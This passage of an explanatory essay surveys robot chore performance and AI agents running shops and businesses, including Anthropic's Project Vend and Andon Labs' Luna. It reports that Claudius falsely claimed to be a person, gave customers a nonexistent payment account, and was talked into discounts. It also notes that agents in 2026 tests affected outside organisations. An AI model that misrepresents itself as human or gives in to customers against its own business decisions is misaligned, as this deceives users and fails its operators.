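- DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. Napkins are all much the same, however.
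- Physical Intelligence reports 95% on T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans.
- Folding a T-shirt that starts inside out takes a robot about twenty times as long as a person.

The napkin-folding robot, like a pocket calculator, is nearly perfect at one narrow job. The evidence of generality is stronger for Physical Intelligence's π0.6, which has also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that wasn't in its training data.

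Chores are harder than warehouse work partly because they have more steps. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step chore only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stores and picks goods, has a much shorter job in a space designed for it. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time. But the two reviewers rated IKEA furniture assembly as at an early research stage in February 2026, which suggests that robots will also struggle with the model Ferrari in Metaculus's harder question.

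That same month, Physical Intelligence described trials of π0.6 at two customers' sites. According to Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), which repeats the company's figures, a laundry robot worked without human help 92% of the time, and another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The 92% measures autonomy, not task success. The other 8% comes to about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence says the newer models have reduced fatigue for its "remote intervention team", so people were still standing by.

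### A shop run by Claude

Most of a shopkeeper's work can be done without a body if someone else stocks the shelves. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this in Project Vend by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, named Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and played the wholesaler.

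The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had them for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other customers began asking for them too. The shop's biggest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

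Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that it made no sense to give Anthropic employees 25% off when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

To avoid these mistakes, Claudius had to compare prices with costs, which takes subtraction, and keep to its decisions, which takes memory. Not knowing what a fridge is would hardly explain the mistakes. Anthropic put much of the blame on the harness, which lacked good business tools and careful instructions. It also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made the model too willing to please customers. For about a day, for reasons that aren't fully understood, Claudius also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

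Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and use a web browser. It also worked with two other AI agents, one that designed merchandise and one, called Seymour Cash, that served as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

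Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure, which required it to check both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. The AI chief executive was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

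The agents still made some odd mistakes. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were willing to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law's text is public, and Claude may well have seen it in training. If so, the mistake was not checking, much as people in the medical trials left out facts they knew. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters later acted as the customers and got the agent to give away its whole stock.

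We can't tell from Project Vend how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic also changed the tools and the instructions during the same months, and its staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

### Larger businesses

Random Developer's 2023 proposal to use a pizza restaurant as a test no longer looks far-fetched. In 2026, Andon Labs gave $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop that sells snacks, candles and books, with human employees to handle the stock.

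Luna hasn't passed. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to staff the shop, so the shop had to close. It offered to send an employee money through a payment account it didn't have. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna eventually dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written.

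Only part of the loss is Luna's doing. The rent is $7,500 a month, so if it comes out of Luna's budget, four months of it would account for $30,000, or nearly half the loss. Many new shops with human managers also lose money in their first few months. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a more encouraging case, a café in Stockholm under another Andon Labs agent, two weeks after the start. But a new café with an AI manager attracts curious people and reporters, so a good first two weeks isn't much evidence either.

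The newest models have had a similar trial without employees. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Andon Labs test from late 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Ranking by profit over 77 hours therefore rewarded an agent for doing almost nothing. Few people would be likely to make a profit from a new business in just over three days either.

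Freelance work allows a fairer comparison, because a person has already done the same job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects, such as animation and product design. Human judges compare the results with a professional's work. In the first round, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is an early baseline and doesn't show what agents can do now.

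Agents that act only through text and code can still affect the world beyond the computer. During tests in 2026, agents from more than one laboratory affected outside organisations.

A shop may lose money because of a poor model, a poor harness or a poor location, and watching it for longer won't show which. To find out, somebody would have to put a person in Luna's position, with the same budget, the same tools and no way of visiting the shop. If the person also lost $62,000, the model would hardly be to blame. If the person did well, somebody could then give Luna better notes and reminders and see whether it stopped forgetting things. Butter-Bench did compare the model with people, so its five attempts per task are better evidence than months of anecdotes about Luna.

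### World models or more data

People who agree that these systems still handle objects badly disagree about how to fix this. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks language models are the wrong foundation, and he used his comparison between a child's visual data and a model's text to support that view. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and co-founder of World Labs, argues that intelligence needs an understanding of space that words can't supply. Both want systems to learn a world model from images, space and movement.

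A typical VLA takes in the camera image and the instruction and outputs the next movement, much as a language model outputs the next token. A robot with a world model can instead predict the results of several possible movements and pick the one whose result is closest to the goal.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, works in this second way. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere 65% to 80% of the time, in laboratories that weren't in the training data. That is very little robot data for such a result, but the task is much simpler than making a sandwich. World Labs has released a system called Marble that turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes. It could be useful for training robots, although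 generating a realistic scene is a different task from acting in it.

On the other side, Physical Intelligence thinks a model trained on text and images already has a sort of theoretical understanding of chores, and mainly lacks varied recordings of robots doing them. Berman and colleagues found that general-purpose models with no special training in robotics were improving from one generation to the next, and they expect this to continue, though they don't claim that more text would be enough. By late 2026, this side had the better record of robots at work, including robots doing laundry and packing at customers' sites. These successes still depended on movement data, however, and in February Rivière and Denain found no robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal.

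The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The robot maker 1X gets its robots' movements from a model that first learned to generate video, which makes it a kind of world model. Rivière and Denain class this approach with vision-language-action models (VLAs) as the same basic bet on broad training before specialized training. Physical Intelligence agrees with LeCun that text doesn't convey physical skills. The camps still disagree about whether to build the rest of the system on language or add language later.

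The published success rates can't show whether a language model or video prediction is the better starting point, because each company uses different robots, recordings and chores. A fair test would build one system from each, give both the same arm and the same hours of practice, and try them in a kitchen neither had seen. Physical Intelligence's comparison with the ordinary vision-language model had roughly this design, but it tested whether robot data helps, and almost everyone on both sides already agreed that it does.
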